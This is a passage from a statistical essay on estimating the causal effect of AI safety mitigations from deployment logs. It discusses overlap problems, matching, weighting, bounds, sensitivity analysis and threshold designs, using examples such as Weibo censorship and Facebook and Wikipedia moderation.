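Extreme propensity scores can also be a statistical artefact. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulate a treatment that depends on one hidden confounder, with good overlap at every value of the confounder. The analyst sees only a large number of rough proxies for it, much as a doctor's notes contain many words loosely related to a patient's condition. As the number of proxies grows, the estimated propensity scores move towards 0 and 1 even though the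 true scores do not.

To correct this, the paper's method, CATR, learns to keep a small set of words. It also penalizes a set if the errors in predicting the treatment from those words are still related to the errors in predicting the outcome, which suggests that the method has dropped a confounder. However, a confounder can be missing without producing a detectable relationship.

Zhang and Cai tested CATR on intensive care notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. The table compares it with three earlier methods. A score counts as extreme if it is below 0.03 or above 0.97. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect. The errors are for an estimator that combines propensity weights with a model of the outcome.

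| Method | Extreme scores | Average absolute error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 0.351 | 87.5% |
| DragonNet | 28.9% | 0.320 | 85.0% |
| DIVA | 1.5% | 0.470 | 72.0% |
| CATR | 10.7% | 0.261 | 90.0% |

CATR has the smallest error. DIVA has by far the fewest extreme scores but the largest error, so good overlap after text adjustment is weak evidence that the adjustment kept the right information. On real patient data, adding CATR to a model that used notes and structured records reduced the share of extreme scores from 24% to zero. Zhang and Cai interpret this as better overlap and stability, not greater accuracy, because the true effect is unknown.

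CATR assumes that the true chance of treatment is moderate once the analyst knows the real confounders. This might hold for a mitigation that human reviewers apply inconsistently. With a deterministic classifier, however, estimated chances near 0 and 1 are correct, and a method that pulls them towards the middle has probably deleted words that the classifier acted on. CATR's check for missing confounders also relies on an assumption better suited to continuous outcomes than to a yes-or-no measure of harm. When the confounding was spread across the whole document, CATR had more bias than the same model without word selection, which is a concern if danger emerges gradually over many turns.

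### Matching censored posts with the ones censors missed

The work on Chinese censorship is the closest analogue to a safety mitigation, because in both cases a system acts on a text after someone has written it. Roberts and colleagues studied how having a post removed affects what happens to the user afterwards. Censors try to be thorough but miss some posts, so the researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical posts by similar users, one removed and one left up.

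Their method, topical inverse regression matching, uses a topic model to describe each post in two ways. The model estimates how much of the post concerns each topic. It also estimates which words are more common in censored posts, both overall and within a topic, and adds up the weights of the words in the post to show how likely it was to be censored. The analyst then matches posts on both descriptions. Because the text may not contain everything the censors used, Roberts and colleagues also matched on the date and on how often the user had posted and been censored before.

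Matching posts from 4,685 users of the platform Weibo produced a sample of 879 posts. For censored users, 25% of later attempts to view their posts returned a message that the post did not exist, compared with 20% for their matches. The groups had not differed on this measure beforehand. The censored users did not post less, so either the censors had begun to watch them more closely or the users had begun to write about more sensitive subjects.

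The published examples vary in how closely the posts match. In one pair, both posts repeat the same news item about a failed Olympic weightlifter almost word for word. In another, both concern unrest over a planned metal plant in the city of Shifang, but the censored post describes residents swearing at the police and refusing to feed them, while the other announces that the authorities have cancelled the project. The censored post is plainly more provocative, and its writer may have been more likely to be censored later even if this post had been left up.

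Roberts and colleagues also tested the method on 3,201 political science articles with a simulated treatment and outcome. The confounder was whether research assistants had classed an article as quantitative, which the method had to recover from the text. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 82.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for matching on topics alone and 0% for the raw comparison. This setting was easier than a deployment log in one respect, since every article had either a 10% or a 25% chance of treatment.

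The same matching procedure can be applied to a mitigation, but it will find matches only if the mitigation also makes mistakes. A team of censors may remove one copy of a post and overlook another, whereas a deterministic classifier gives identical inputs the same score. It will miss a dangerous request only if that request differs in some way from the ones it catches, and that difference may itself matter for harm.

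### How text adjustment performs when the answer is known

Weld and colleagues evaluated nine methods in 648 experiments on Reddit and Twitter data. They divided users at random into two hidden groups and marked one group with invented posts. In the standard version, 90% of the marked group and 10% of the other group received the treatment. Raising the marked group's rate to 95% helped the methods predict who had received the treatment but made their estimates of the effect worse. Weld and colleagues therefore warn that accurate prediction of treatment often means treated and untreated users are too different to compare.

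An accuracy of 99% is a bad sign in a propensity model fitted to a log, although it would be a success in most machine learning. It means that the model reproduces the classifier's decisions and that few triggered conversations have comparable untriggered conversations to match with. Low accuracy isn't reassuring either, because the model may not capture how dangerous the conversations are at all.

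In what Weld and colleagues call a placebo test, eight of the nine methods reported an effect significantly different from zero when the true ATE was zero. Unlike a medical placebo, the treatment had real effects, raising the outcome by 0.9 in the marked group and lowering it by 0.9 in the other, so that the two cancelled out. Most of the treated users were in the marked group, and if the other group kept its 10% chance of treatment, the ATT was about +0.73. A method that gave more weight to the treated population would fail this test even if its estimate was correct for that population.

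They also compared the methods on a real moderation decision, using the histories of 13,786 users of Reddit's science forum to test whether having a post removed in 2018 changed how much a user posted there in 2019. All nine methods predicted removals about equally well, but their estimates of the effect differed noticeably, and only some were significant. An evaluator who ran only one method on the log would not have seen this disagreement.

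### Classifier errors as usable variation

Defenders of matching can reply that real classifiers miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones, often for reasons unrelated to harm, such as an unusual spelling. Because of these errors, some conversations would get the mitigation and other, equally dangerous ones would not, almost as in a randomized experiment.

*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) makes a more general version of this argument. An algorithm can act only on its inputs, so among cases with the same inputs, its decision can't depend on anything hidden, such as a user's intent, and is as good as random. Narita and Yata applied this idea to US pandemic relief for hospitals, which the government allocated by a formula. A simple regression suggested that each extra million dollars enabled a hospital to take 5.58 more Covid patients. When they adjusted for how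 the formula treated similar hospitals, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, which they interpret as little or no benefit.

The argument removes confounding but doesn't solve the overlap problem. Narita and Yata prove that an effect can be recovered for a given set of inputs only if very similar inputs receive different decisions. For a deterministic classifier, this happens only close to the threshold. The analyst must also know the algorithm and be able to run it on altered inputs, which a developer can do but an outside researcher with transcripts usually can't. Estimating the classifier's behaviour from the log is a poor substitute. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) points out that algorithms which assign treatment using complex functions of many variables are the ones whose propensity scores are hard to estimate.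 If a system assigns treatment partly at random, analysts should use the known probabilities.

Away from the threshold, whether matching gives the right ATT depends on why the classifier erred. If an irrelevant quirk of spelling caused it to miss the five dangerous conversations about the bacterium, those five would have the same 40% harm rate as the 95 it caught, and matching would give the right ATT. But the users may have disguised their requests. People who do that may be more determined, and the same disguise may also make the model less likely to refuse. If 60% of the missed conversations ended in a harmful reply, the estimated ATT would be −45.7 points instead of −27.4. Alternatively, the classifier may have missed requests that were too vague to lead to much harm. If only 10% of those ended in harm, the mitigation would appear to have no effect.

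So for the ATT, the cause of the error must be unrelated to Y(0) among conversations that the evaluator treats as equally dangerous. An unusual spelling meets this condition only if the model is as likely to interpret it correctly as the normal one. The evaluator also needs a measure of danger that doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes. One option is to have specialists rate the text up to the point where the mitigation could fire, without telling them whether it did. A second classifier trained on similar data might also rate the missed requests as harmless, and the evaluator would then never find the dangerous conversations that could serve as matches.

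False alarms are usually easier to find, but they don't show how much harm the mitigation prevents among the 95 dangerous conversations, which make up most of the ATT. Comparing the 9 ordinary conversations that the mitigation flagged with the 891 it left alone can only show how firing affects ordinary users, including how often it deprives them of a useful answer.

Matching on prompts fails when randomness in the model's answers affects both whether the mitigation fires and what Y(0) would have been. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a classifier that checks answers may fire on one copy of a prompt and not on another. Suppose 1,000 users send an identical dangerous prompt, the model gives a harmful answer to 400 of them and refuses the rest, and the classifier blocks all 400 harmful answers. The prompts match perfectly, and each has a 40% chance of triggering the classifier.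 No conversation ends in harm, whether or not the classifier fired, so matching estimates an effect of zero. The true ATT is −100 percentage points, because all 400 triggered conversations would have ended in harm without the block.

### Matching on turns written after the trigger

An evaluator who matches conversations by comparing whole transcripts also matches on turns that the mitigation may have changed. This biases the estimate even if the trigger fires completely at random.

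Suppose a mitigation fires at random on 1,000 of 2,000 conversations. Half the users in each group are determined to get a harmful answer and half are casual. If the mitigation doesn't fire, everyone continues, and 40% of the determined users and 2% of the casual ones later receive a harmful reply. If it fires, all the determined users continue but 90% of the casual ones leave. The harm rate falls to 20% among the determined users and stays at 2% among the 50 casual users who remain. Harm occurs in 101 of the 1,000 triggered conversations, compared with 210 of the others, so the true effect is −10.9 percentage points.

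Now suppose the evaluator keeps only conversations that continued, perhaps because the matching procedure needs a few more messages to judge the topic. This leaves 550 triggered conversations, of which 101, or 18.4%, end in harm. The other group still has all 1,000 conversations and a harm rate of 21.0%. The estimated effect shrinks to −2.6 points because 91% of the remaining triggered users are determined, compared with 50% of the other group. If the mitigation had not affected the determined users at all, it would appear to raise the harm rate by 15.5 points.

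Text from after the trigger can enter a study by accident. An embedding of the full transcript also encodes the refusal message or the substitute model's reply. An automatic topic label may depend on the whole conversation too, so a chat that began with a dangerous request and moved to cooking after a refusal could be labeled "cooking". Account records have the same problem if the developer exports them later. The Weibo study found that being censored once made further censorship more likely, so a count of a user's past flags, taken months after the conversation, might include flags that the mitigation caused.

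A propensity model that predicts firing almost perfectly may therefore have reconstructed the classifier, or its features may include the refusal itself. To tell which, the evaluator can cut every transcript just before the message or answer on which the mitigation could fire, restore account records to their state at that moment, and refit the model. If accuracy falls sharply, some of the features were recorded after the trigger, but if it stays high, the shortage of comparable conversations is real.

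## What is estimated once unmatched cases are dropped

When a triggered conversation has no comparable untriggered one, an evaluator will often drop it and average over the rest. The evaluator may still call the result the ATT, but it describes only the triggered conversations that had matches. For a safety mitigation, the matched conversations tend to be the less dangerous ones, because a good classifier fires most reliably on the conversations the developer built it to stop.

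Suppose a developer improves the classifier in the three-band log so that the mitigation fires on all 1,000 high-risk conversations instead of 800. Nothing else changes. There are now 1,990 triggered conversations, and the true ATT is

(1,000 × −30 + 900 × −5 + 90 × 0) / 1,990 = −17.3 points.

The log no longer contains any untriggered high-risk conversations, so matching can use only the 990 triggered conversations in the other two bands:

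(900 × −5 + 90 × 0) / 990 = −4.5 points.

Before the classifier was improved, matching with replacement gave the true ATT of −15.9. Afterwards, the true effect was larger, but the estimate was less than a third of its earlier size. An evaluator comparing the two estimates would conclude that the better classifier had weakened the mitigation.

The same mistake makes the deployment effect look too small. The mitigation now prevents 345 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations, 300 of them in the high band, but multiplying −4.5 points by the full firing rate of 1.99% gives 90. The usual diagnostics don't reveal the error because the 990 pairs are perfectly balanced. The 95% confidence interval for the −4.5-point estimate runs from −6.5 to −2.6 points, and a larger log would narrow it without correcting the estimate.

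### Calipers, trimming and weights

Statisticians have several remedies for poor overlap. The table applies them to the altered log, where the true ATT is −17.3.

| Method | Whom the result describes | Estimate in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest match, however distant | All 1,990 triggered conversations, but with bad matches for 1,000 of them | −1.3 |
| Caliper | The 990 medium- and low-risk triggered conversations | −4.5 |
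| Dropping propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 | All 9,000 medium-risk conversations | −5.0 |
| Overlap weights | Mostly medium-risk conversations | −4.5 |
| Weighting by the odds of firing, keeping every triggered conversation | No single population | −0.9 |

A caliper is the maximum distance allowed between matched conversations. Without one, nearest-neighbour matching would again pair high-risk conversations with medium-risk ones; the caliper discards the high-risk conversations instead. In a real log, where danger varies continuously, the caliper's width determines how many of the most dangerous conversations remain, so two evaluators who use different calipers may be estimating effects for different groups.

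Trimming drops conversations whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) looked for the subsample in which an average effect can be estimated most precisely, and found that keeping scores between 0.1 and 0.9 approximates it well for a wide range of distributions. The rule suits treatments that many people receive. When a mitigation fires on 2% of traffic, almost all scores are far below 0.1, so the rule discards the low band, which is 90% of the log, along with the high band.

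The medium band is kept only because its score is exactly 0.1. If the mitigation had fired on 899 of those conversations instead of 900, the estimated score would have been 0.0999 and no conversations would have remained. Zigler and Cefalu (2017), in *Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment for Estimating Causal Effects with Limited Overlap*, criticize trimming for this kind of fragility, since analysts choose one cutoff among many reasonable ones and then treat the estimated scores as known. They instead include each case at random, over many repetitions, with a probability equal to its estimated chance of having received the opposite treatment. The final estimate then reflects uncertainty about which cases belong in the study, but a conversation that was certain to trigger the mitigation would still never be included.

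If the target is the ATT, only scores near 1 cause problems. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity*, found no common standard for handling them. Some researchers drop all cases with high scores, treated and untreated. Others, including Liu and colleagues, drop only the untreated ones, which leaves the treated group intact.

The last row of the table shows the danger of that choice. The triggered side includes the high band and has a harm rate of 6.4%, while the weighted untriggered side can represent only the other two bands and has a rate of 7.3%. The difference of −0.9 points isn't the average effect in any group of conversations, because the two sides cover different groups.

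Truncation caps large weights without dropping any cases, but it can distort the result almost as much as dropping cases does. Suppose the mitigation fires on 98% of high-risk conversations. Each of the 20 that it misses should count 49 times to stand in for the 980 it catches. If the evaluator treats every propensity score above 0.9 as 0.9, each counts only nine times, and the estimate is −6.0 points when the true ATT is −17.2.

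Overlap weights need no cutoff. A triggered conversation gets the weight 1 − e(x) and an untriggered one gets e(x), so conversations count for less when their treatment is more predictable. Li and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other weights in the same family give a smaller variance in large samples. Barnard and colleagues point out that this result requires outcomes to be equally variable across all conversations, which they aren't when harm is concentrated in a few. In the original log, the standard error is about 0.7 points for the overlap-weighted average effect (ATO) and about 0.3 for the ATE, but the ATO's standard error is much smaller relative to the size of its estimate. In the altered log, every high-risk conversation has an overlap weight of zero.

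Ben-Michael and Keele (2022), in *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated*, tried to keep the original population instead. Ordinary weights come from a model of each case's probability of treatment, and they become unstable when those probabilities are extreme. Balancing weights are chosen to make the features of the treated and untreated groups as similar as possible, with a penalty on very large weights. In two of three simulations, balancing weights gave unbiased estimates of the ATT at every level of overlap tested, whereas ordinary weights were badly biased when overlap was poor. In the third, balancing weights were also biased at the two lowest of the five overlap levels.

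Balancing weights can make it possible to estimate an ATT when comparable conversations are scarce, for example if the high band had 20 untriggered conversations. With none in that band, no set of weights can give the untriggered group a share of high-risk conversations.

When overlap is doubtful, Ben-Michael and Keele advise estimating both the ATT, with balancing weights, and the ATO, with overlap weights. If the two agree, they take this as evidence that the data can support an ATT. If not, they recommend treating the ATO as the effect that the data can identify. This check can mislead someone evaluating a mitigation, whether the estimates agree or differ. In the original log, the ATT of −15.9 and the ATO of −8.3 are both correct, and they differ only because the mitigation does more good in riskier conversations. In the altered log, an evaluator who had already dropped the high band would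 get −4.5 from both methods and might be reassured by the agreement.

### Estimand mismatch

Barnard and colleagues' split of the total error makes it easier to compare these methods:

estimate − effect wanted = (estimate − effect targeted) + (effect targeted − effect wanted).

Here "estimate" means its average over repeated samples. The first bracket is statistical bias and the second is estimand mismatch.

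Nearest-neighbour matching without a caliper targets the ATT, which is the effect wanted, so its mismatch is zero and its entire 16.1-point error is statistical bias. With a caliper, the statistical bias disappears, but the mismatch is −4.5 − (−17.3), or 12.8 points. The evaluator then has a correct estimate for half of the triggered conversations instead of a wrong estimate for the full set, which is an improvement only if the evaluator reports which half the estimate covers.

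To manage the trade-off, Barnard and colleagues consider a whole family of weights,

h(x) = e(x)^c × (1 − e(x))^d,

where c and d lie between 0 and 1. Setting c = 1 and d = 0 gives the ATT, and setting both to 1 gives the ATO. In the original log, going halfway, with d = 0.5, gives −11.5 points and reduces the mismatch from 7.6 to 4.4. In simulations with the ATE as the target, intermediate weights chosen by their procedure had a smaller mean squared error than either the ATE or the ATO estimator.

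The procedure compares the features of the weighted sample with those of the intended population and looks for weights that keep the two similar without too much bias or variance. In the altered log, this comparison would immediately reveal the problem, since high-risk conversations make up 50% of the triggered group and none of the matched sample. But no useful compromise is available, because when e(x) is 1, the factor 1 − e(x) is zero, so any d above zero removes the high band completely.

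Evidence that the choice of population matters little may come from a dataset in which the treatment effect varies little between patients. Researchers have repeatedly tested these methods on a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom received right heart catheterization, an invasive form of heart monitoring. Ben-Michael and Keele estimated that it raised deaths within 30 days by 6.5 percentage points among the patients who received it and by 6.7 points in the overlap population. Barnard and colleagues' estimates of the effect on survival ranged from about −5.6 points for all patients (the ATE) to −6.5 for the overlap population (the ATO), and they found little sign that the effect varied much between patients. The effect of a mitigation against rare harms almost inevitably varies between conversations, so the choice of population may matter more there.

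### How a new embedding can change the population

An evaluator who reports an ATO also has to say which features went into the propensity score. *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (Okubo, 2026) proves that the ATE and the ATT are the same for every valid set of features, while the ATO generally depends on which valid set is used. A set is valid if adjusting for it removes all confounding and leaves overlap.

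The ATT weights each conversation by its score, e(x). If a finer set of features splits a group of conversations into smaller ones, their scores change but still average to the group's firing rate, so the group's total weight stays the same. Under the ATO, the total can change because the weight, e(x) − e(x)², includes a squared term whose average depends on how the group is split. Okubo shows that only weights of the form a + b × e(x) avoid this dependence, and the ATE, the ATT and the ATU all have weights of this form.

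Suppose a new embedding captures a formatting quirk found in a tenth of the medium-risk conversations in the original log. The quirk is unrelated to harm, but it makes the classifier fire on 91% of those conversations, compared with 1% of the other medium-risk ones. The band's overall firing rate is still 10%, but its total overlap weight falls from 810 to 154 because the mitigation's action has become much easier to predict.

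| Estimand | Risk band only | Risk band and formatting quirk |
|---|---|---|
| ATE | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| ATT | −15.9 | −15.9 |
| ATO | −8.3 | −13.8 |

Both ATOs are unbiased, so two teams could analyse the same log correctly with different embeddings and disagree by more than five points. The shift in Okubo's example is much smaller, from 0.610 to 0.615. Its size depends on how much better the new features predict treatment and on how much the effect varies. One solution Okubo suggests is to fix the weights in advance using a reference set of features.

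The ATT stays this stable only if the evaluator doesn't drop any conversations. With the new embedding, trimming scores above 0.9 removes 819 of the 900 triggered medium-risk conversations, and the trimmed "ATT" moves from −15.9 to −25.1. This time the removed conversations are less dangerous than average, so the effect looks too large.

Adjusting for extra features can change the precision of an ATT estimate even when the population stays the same. In one of Okubo's simulated designs, with a fairly rare treatment, adjusting for an additional predictor of the untreated outcome raised the theoretical variance by 14%. In a mirror-image design with a common treatment, it lowered the variance by 21%. An evaluator shouldn't leave out a likely confounder for this reason, but adding every available feature can make the estimate less precise.

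### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can also keep every conversation and report a range. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) gives such a range for the ATE when the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. The method estimates what the data can support and, where overlap fails, replaces the missing average outcome first with its lowest possible value and then with its highest.

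For a yes-or-no outcome, the harm rate must lie between 0% and 100%. In the altered log, the only missing quantity is the rate that high-risk conversations would have had without the mitigation. Their rate with it is 10%, so the effect in that band is somewhere between +10 points, if none would otherwise have ended in harm, and −90 points, if all would have. The other bands' effects are −5 and 0, as before. The ATE therefore lies between

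(1,000 × −90 + 9,000 × −5 + 90,000 × 0) / 100,000 = −1.35 points

and

(1,000 × 10 + 9,000 × −5 + 90,000 × 0) / 100,000 = −0.35 points.

The interval is one point wide because 1% of conversations lack overlap. Both ends are negative, so applying the mitigation to every conversation would reduce harm even in the worst case.

The same reasoning gives a much wider range for the ATT, because the high band makes up half of the triggered conversations:

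(1,000 × −90 + 900 × −5 + 90 × 0) / 1,990 = −47.5 points

to

(1,000 × 10 + 900 × −5 + 90 × 0) / 1,990 = +2.8 points.

This range includes the true value, −17.3, but also zero. The evaluator can be sure of the sign of the ATE but not of the ATT. Universal firing would prevent 450 harmful replies in the medium band, enough to outweigh the 100 that the mitigation might conceivably cause in the high band. As deployed, the mitigation prevents only 45 in the medium band, too few to settle the sign of the ATT.

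Even with this wide range, the evaluator can work out which assumptions would imply that the mitigation helps. The ATT is negative if more than 5.5% of high-risk conversations would have ended in harm without the mitigation. The corresponding rate in the medium band is 8%, so the mitigation helps if high-risk conversations are at least as dangerous as medium-risk ones. Alternatively, if firing never raises the rate of harm in the high band, the ATT must be −2.3 points or lower. This assumption is plausible for a refusal but less safe for a fallback model, which might answer what the original model would have refused.

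Getting a single number requires a stronger assumption. Zigler and Cefalu note that when there is no overlap at all, causal inference depends on extrapolating from a model. In the altered log, the harm rates without firing are 0.1% in the low band and 8% in the medium band. Two curves that fit these rates exactly give different results for the high band. If the evaluator treats the bands as equally spaced, a straight line gives a high-band rate of 15.9% and an ATT of −5.2 points. A straight line on the log-odds scale, as in a standard logistic regression, gives a rate of 88% and an ATT of −41.6 points.

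The ATE bounds are informative only if the classifier makes a few mistakes in every band. The low band counts as having overlap because the mitigation fires on 0.1% of its conversations. If it never fired there, 91% of all conversations would lack overlap and the ATE could be anywhere from −1.4 to +89.6 points, but the ATT range would hardly change.

Susmann and colleagues also allow for sampling error and let the analyst treat very thin overlap as no overlap. In the catheterization data, their 95% interval for the effect on survival was −10 to −3 points. A standard method gave an interval covering every possible value, because a few patients had very large weights. Their method suits data like these, where cases without overlap are a small part of the population the effect describes, but such cases may make up most of the population for the ATT of a selective mitigation.

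All these bounds assume no hidden confounding in the bands with overlap. Susmann and colleagues contrast them with older bounds, often named after the economist Charles Manski, that drop this assumption too. In the altered log, the older bounds run from −2.6 to +97.4 points for the ATE and from −93.6 to +6.4 points for the ATT. Both ranges include zero, as such ranges always do without further assumptions.

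### Hidden confounding in matched pairs

An evaluator can ask how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a result, which is a middle course between assuming there is none and allowing any amount. *A First Course in Causal Inference* covers the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method for doing this with matched pairs. The method uses a number, Γ (gamma), which is the largest factor by which two conversations with the same recorded features could differ in their odds of triggering the mitigation. If Γ is 1, both members of a pair were equally likely to be the triggered one. If Γ is 2, the chance that a particular member was the triggered one could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

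Of the 990 pairs in the altered log, only those in which exactly one conversation ends in harm give evidence about the direction of the effect. On average, there are about 95 such pairs, and in about 70 of them the harmful conversation is the untriggered one. If the mitigation did nothing and Γ were 1, we would expect an even split, and a result this lopsided would occur only a few times in a million.

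Conversations heading for harm might, for some hidden reason, have been less likely to trigger the mitigation. In that case, even if the mitigation had no effect, the harmful member of a pair would be the untriggered one with a probability of up to Γ / (1 + Γ). The evaluator raises Γ until 70 out of 95 is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, at about Γ = 1.9. Hidden confounding weaker than that couldn't account for the apparent benefit.

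Confounding could make a mitigation appear to reduce harm if the triggered conversations were already less dangerous than the others. This could happen if determined users disguise dangerous requests so that the classifier misses them. The opposite pattern is more familiar, because classifiers are supposed to fire more often on conversations heading for harm, and it would hide a real benefit. An evaluator who finds no effect, or an apparent increase in harm, should therefore ask how large Γ would have to be to conceal a real reduction.

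Values of Γ that would seem large in medicine may be far too small here. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations about a bacterium, the mitigation fired on 95% of dangerous conversations and 1% of ordinary ones. If an evaluator matched only on topic, the odds of firing could still differ between matched conversations by a factor of (95/5) / (9/891), or about 1,900. A result that survives a Γ of 2 or 3 is reassuring only if the recorded features already capture nearly everything the classifier detects.

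The method also tests whether there is any effect, so a small p-value at a given Γ doesn't show how large the effect is. The test can support the finding that the mitigation reduced harm in the 990 matched conversations. The other 1,000 triggered conversations belong to no pair, so the test provides no evidence about them at any value of Γ.

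## Thresholds, rollouts and holdouts

A developer can get a comparison group from the way it triggers the mitigation, without searching for matches. It can compare conversations that score just above the classifier's threshold with those just below it, compare flagged conversations from before and after the mitigation was switched on, or withhold the mitigation from some flagged conversations at random. Each approach estimates the effect for a different population.

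Suppose a classifier scores every conversation from 0 to 1 and the mitigation fires at 0.5 or above. It fires on 2,000 of 100,000 conversations.

| Score | Conversations | Harm without firing | Harm with firing | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1,000 | 8% | 3% | −5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 600 | 20% | 5% | −15 |
| Above 0.8 | 400 | 50% | 10% | −40 |

The mitigation prevents 300 harmful replies, so the ATT is −300/2,000, or −15 points.

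### Just above and just below the threshold

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a conversation that scores 0.501 is about as dangerous as one that scores 0.499, but the mitigation fires only on the first. If 6% of conversations just below the threshold end in harm, and 2% of those just above it, the effect at the threshold is −4 percentage points. The design requires only that the harm rate would change smoothly as the score passes 0.5, both if the mitigation fired on every conversation and if it fired on none, so the evaluator doesn't have to measure intent.

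The −4 differs from both the ATT and the ATE. The ATT also averages over the 400 highest-scoring conversations, where the mitigation does ten times as much good. Every conversation with a score of 0.9 received the mitigation, so the log can't show how one would have gone without it. The ATE also covers the 98,000 conversations below the threshold. If applying the mitigation to them would lower their harm rate by 0.2 points on average, the ATE is −0.5.

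The effect at the threshold does help a developer decide whether to move the threshold slightly. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) interprets it this way, as a marginal policy effect. Let V(c) be the overall harm rate when the threshold is c, τ(s) the effect at score s, and f(s) the density of conversations at that score. Then

V(c) = E[Y(0)] + ∫ τ(s) f(s) ds, integrating from c to 1,

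and the slope is V′(c) = −τ(c) f(c). Lowering the threshold just enough to fire on 100 more conversations would therefore prevent about four harmful replies. A developer who relied on the ATT would expect 15.

That prediction assumes users don't react to the new threshold. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) allows each person's score to depend on where the threshold is. If users start rewording their requests after the developer lowers the threshold, f(s) changes, and the prediction can be wrong even if the original estimate was right. A developer could measure the full effect, including any change in users' behavior, by randomly assigning separate groups of users to a strict or a lenient threshold.

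Crossing a threshold sometimes only makes firing more likely. The fuzzy version of the design handles this by dividing one jump by another. With S for the score,

effect at c = (E[Y | S just above c] − E[Y | S just below c]) / (P(fired | S just above c) − P(fired | S just below c)).

The two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would need this formula because it flags only some of the exchanges that cross the first-stage probe's threshold. Suppose the system fires on 4% of exchanges just above that threshold, and the harm rate falls from 2.0% just below it to 1.6% just above. The estimate is −0.4/0.04, or −10 percentage points.

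That estimate describes only the 4%. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a test of AI systems on causal problems, defines the population as "compliers at the cutoff", meaning cases that would be treated just above the threshold but not just below it. The design also requires that crossing the threshold affects the outcome only through whether the mitigation fires, and never makes it less likely to fire.

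### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

The best example of this design on a large platform is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), a study of 412 million Facebook comments that 1.3 million US adults posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the user if the score passed a second, higher threshold. The design had to be fuzzy because user reports could lead to deletion below the threshold, and other systems could exempt a comment above it.

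For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold, and gave more weight to comments closer to it. They counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. Among first offenders, deletion cut these later violations by 0.117 per user over seven days (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.151). Users just below the threshold averaged about 0.23, so deletion roughly halved the number.

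Some of that drop may come from people posting less, since deletion also reduced comments and posts by 4.6 over the same week, from about 13. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that the effect on posting faded over four weeks while the effect on violations lasted, and conclude that deletion deterred rule-breaking without deterring participation. The evidence for fading is weak, because the four-week estimate for posting is −2.0 with an interval from −10.1 to 6.1, which includes the original drop of 4.6.

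Hiding a comment had no detectable effect. The seven-day estimate for first offenders was an increase of 0.007 violations, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. This interval rules out a reduction close to the size of deletion's, but only for comments at the hiding threshold. The researchers point out that hiding might have a larger effect at a higher score.

The study compared deletion with hiding, because Facebook hid the comments just below the deletion threshold. This result can't be added to the effect of hiding to get the effect of deletion compared with leaving a comment alone. That would require the effect of hiding at the deletion threshold, but the study measured it at the lower threshold, on milder comments.

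The 0.117 is therefore the effect of deleting a comment instead of hiding it, among users whose first borderline comment scored near the deletion threshold, and only where the score determined which action was taken. An ATT for deletion would include the most explicit threats, which score far above the threshold and have no hidden counterparts to compare with. An ATE would include ordinary comments, which nobody proposes to delete.

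The choice of unit also matters, because averaging only over the users whose comments Facebook deleted would miss the effect on everyone else in the thread. In a thread-level analysis, deleting a comment in a thread with 20 or fewer comments prevented 0.95 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 later violations in threads just below the threshold. Most of the reduction was among users other than the original commenter.

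### Three thresholds on Wikipedia

A single threshold can't show how the effect changes with the score. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studies a tool with three thresholds. The tool puts coloured flags on Wikipedia edits according to a machine learning score for how likely each edit is to be damaging, and human editors then decide whether to revert the edit. The study covers 23 language editions and compares edits that scored within 0.03 of each threshold. The table gives the midpoints of the estimates for English Wikipedia.

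| Flag | Reverted, just below | Reverted, just above | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.7% | 17.3% | 11.6 |
| Likely damaging | 25.1% | 47.4% | 22.3 |
| Very likely damaging | 72.8% | 80.3% | 7.5 |

The effect is larger in the second row than in the first but smallest in the third, so extrapolating from the first two rows would have given the wrong prediction. The third effect is small partly because editors already revert most of those edits without the strongest flag. A mitigation could show the same pattern if the model already refuses the most blatant requests on its own.

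The effect also differs between editors at the same threshold. At the lowest threshold, a flag raised the chance of a revert by 9.7 percentage points for registered editors and 5.7 for unregistered ones. Unregistered editors made 45% of the edits near that threshold and 87% of those near the next. The effect measured at a threshold is therefore an average that depends on the mix of editors near it.

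TeBlunthuis and colleagues have less confidence in the highest threshold, because on some language editions bots automatically revert edits that reach it. The jump there may combine the effects of the flag and the bots. An evaluator of a mitigation should check for the same problem. If a score of 0.5 triggers a refusal and also sends the account to a human reviewer, the design measures the combined effect of the refusal and the review.

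The researchers also had to reconstruct which threshold applied to each edit, since it varied over time and between languages. They used the score logged at the time and the server records of every configuration change. Fable 5's classifiers have changed several times since launch, so an evaluator would need similar records.

### Scores in a live conversation

A Facebook comment is scored once, but a classifier may score a conversation at every message. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses a similar case, hospital alerts based on AI scores that update throughout a patient's stay. The analyst has to choose one score per patient. The maximum is attractive because it shows whether the patient ever crossed the threshold.

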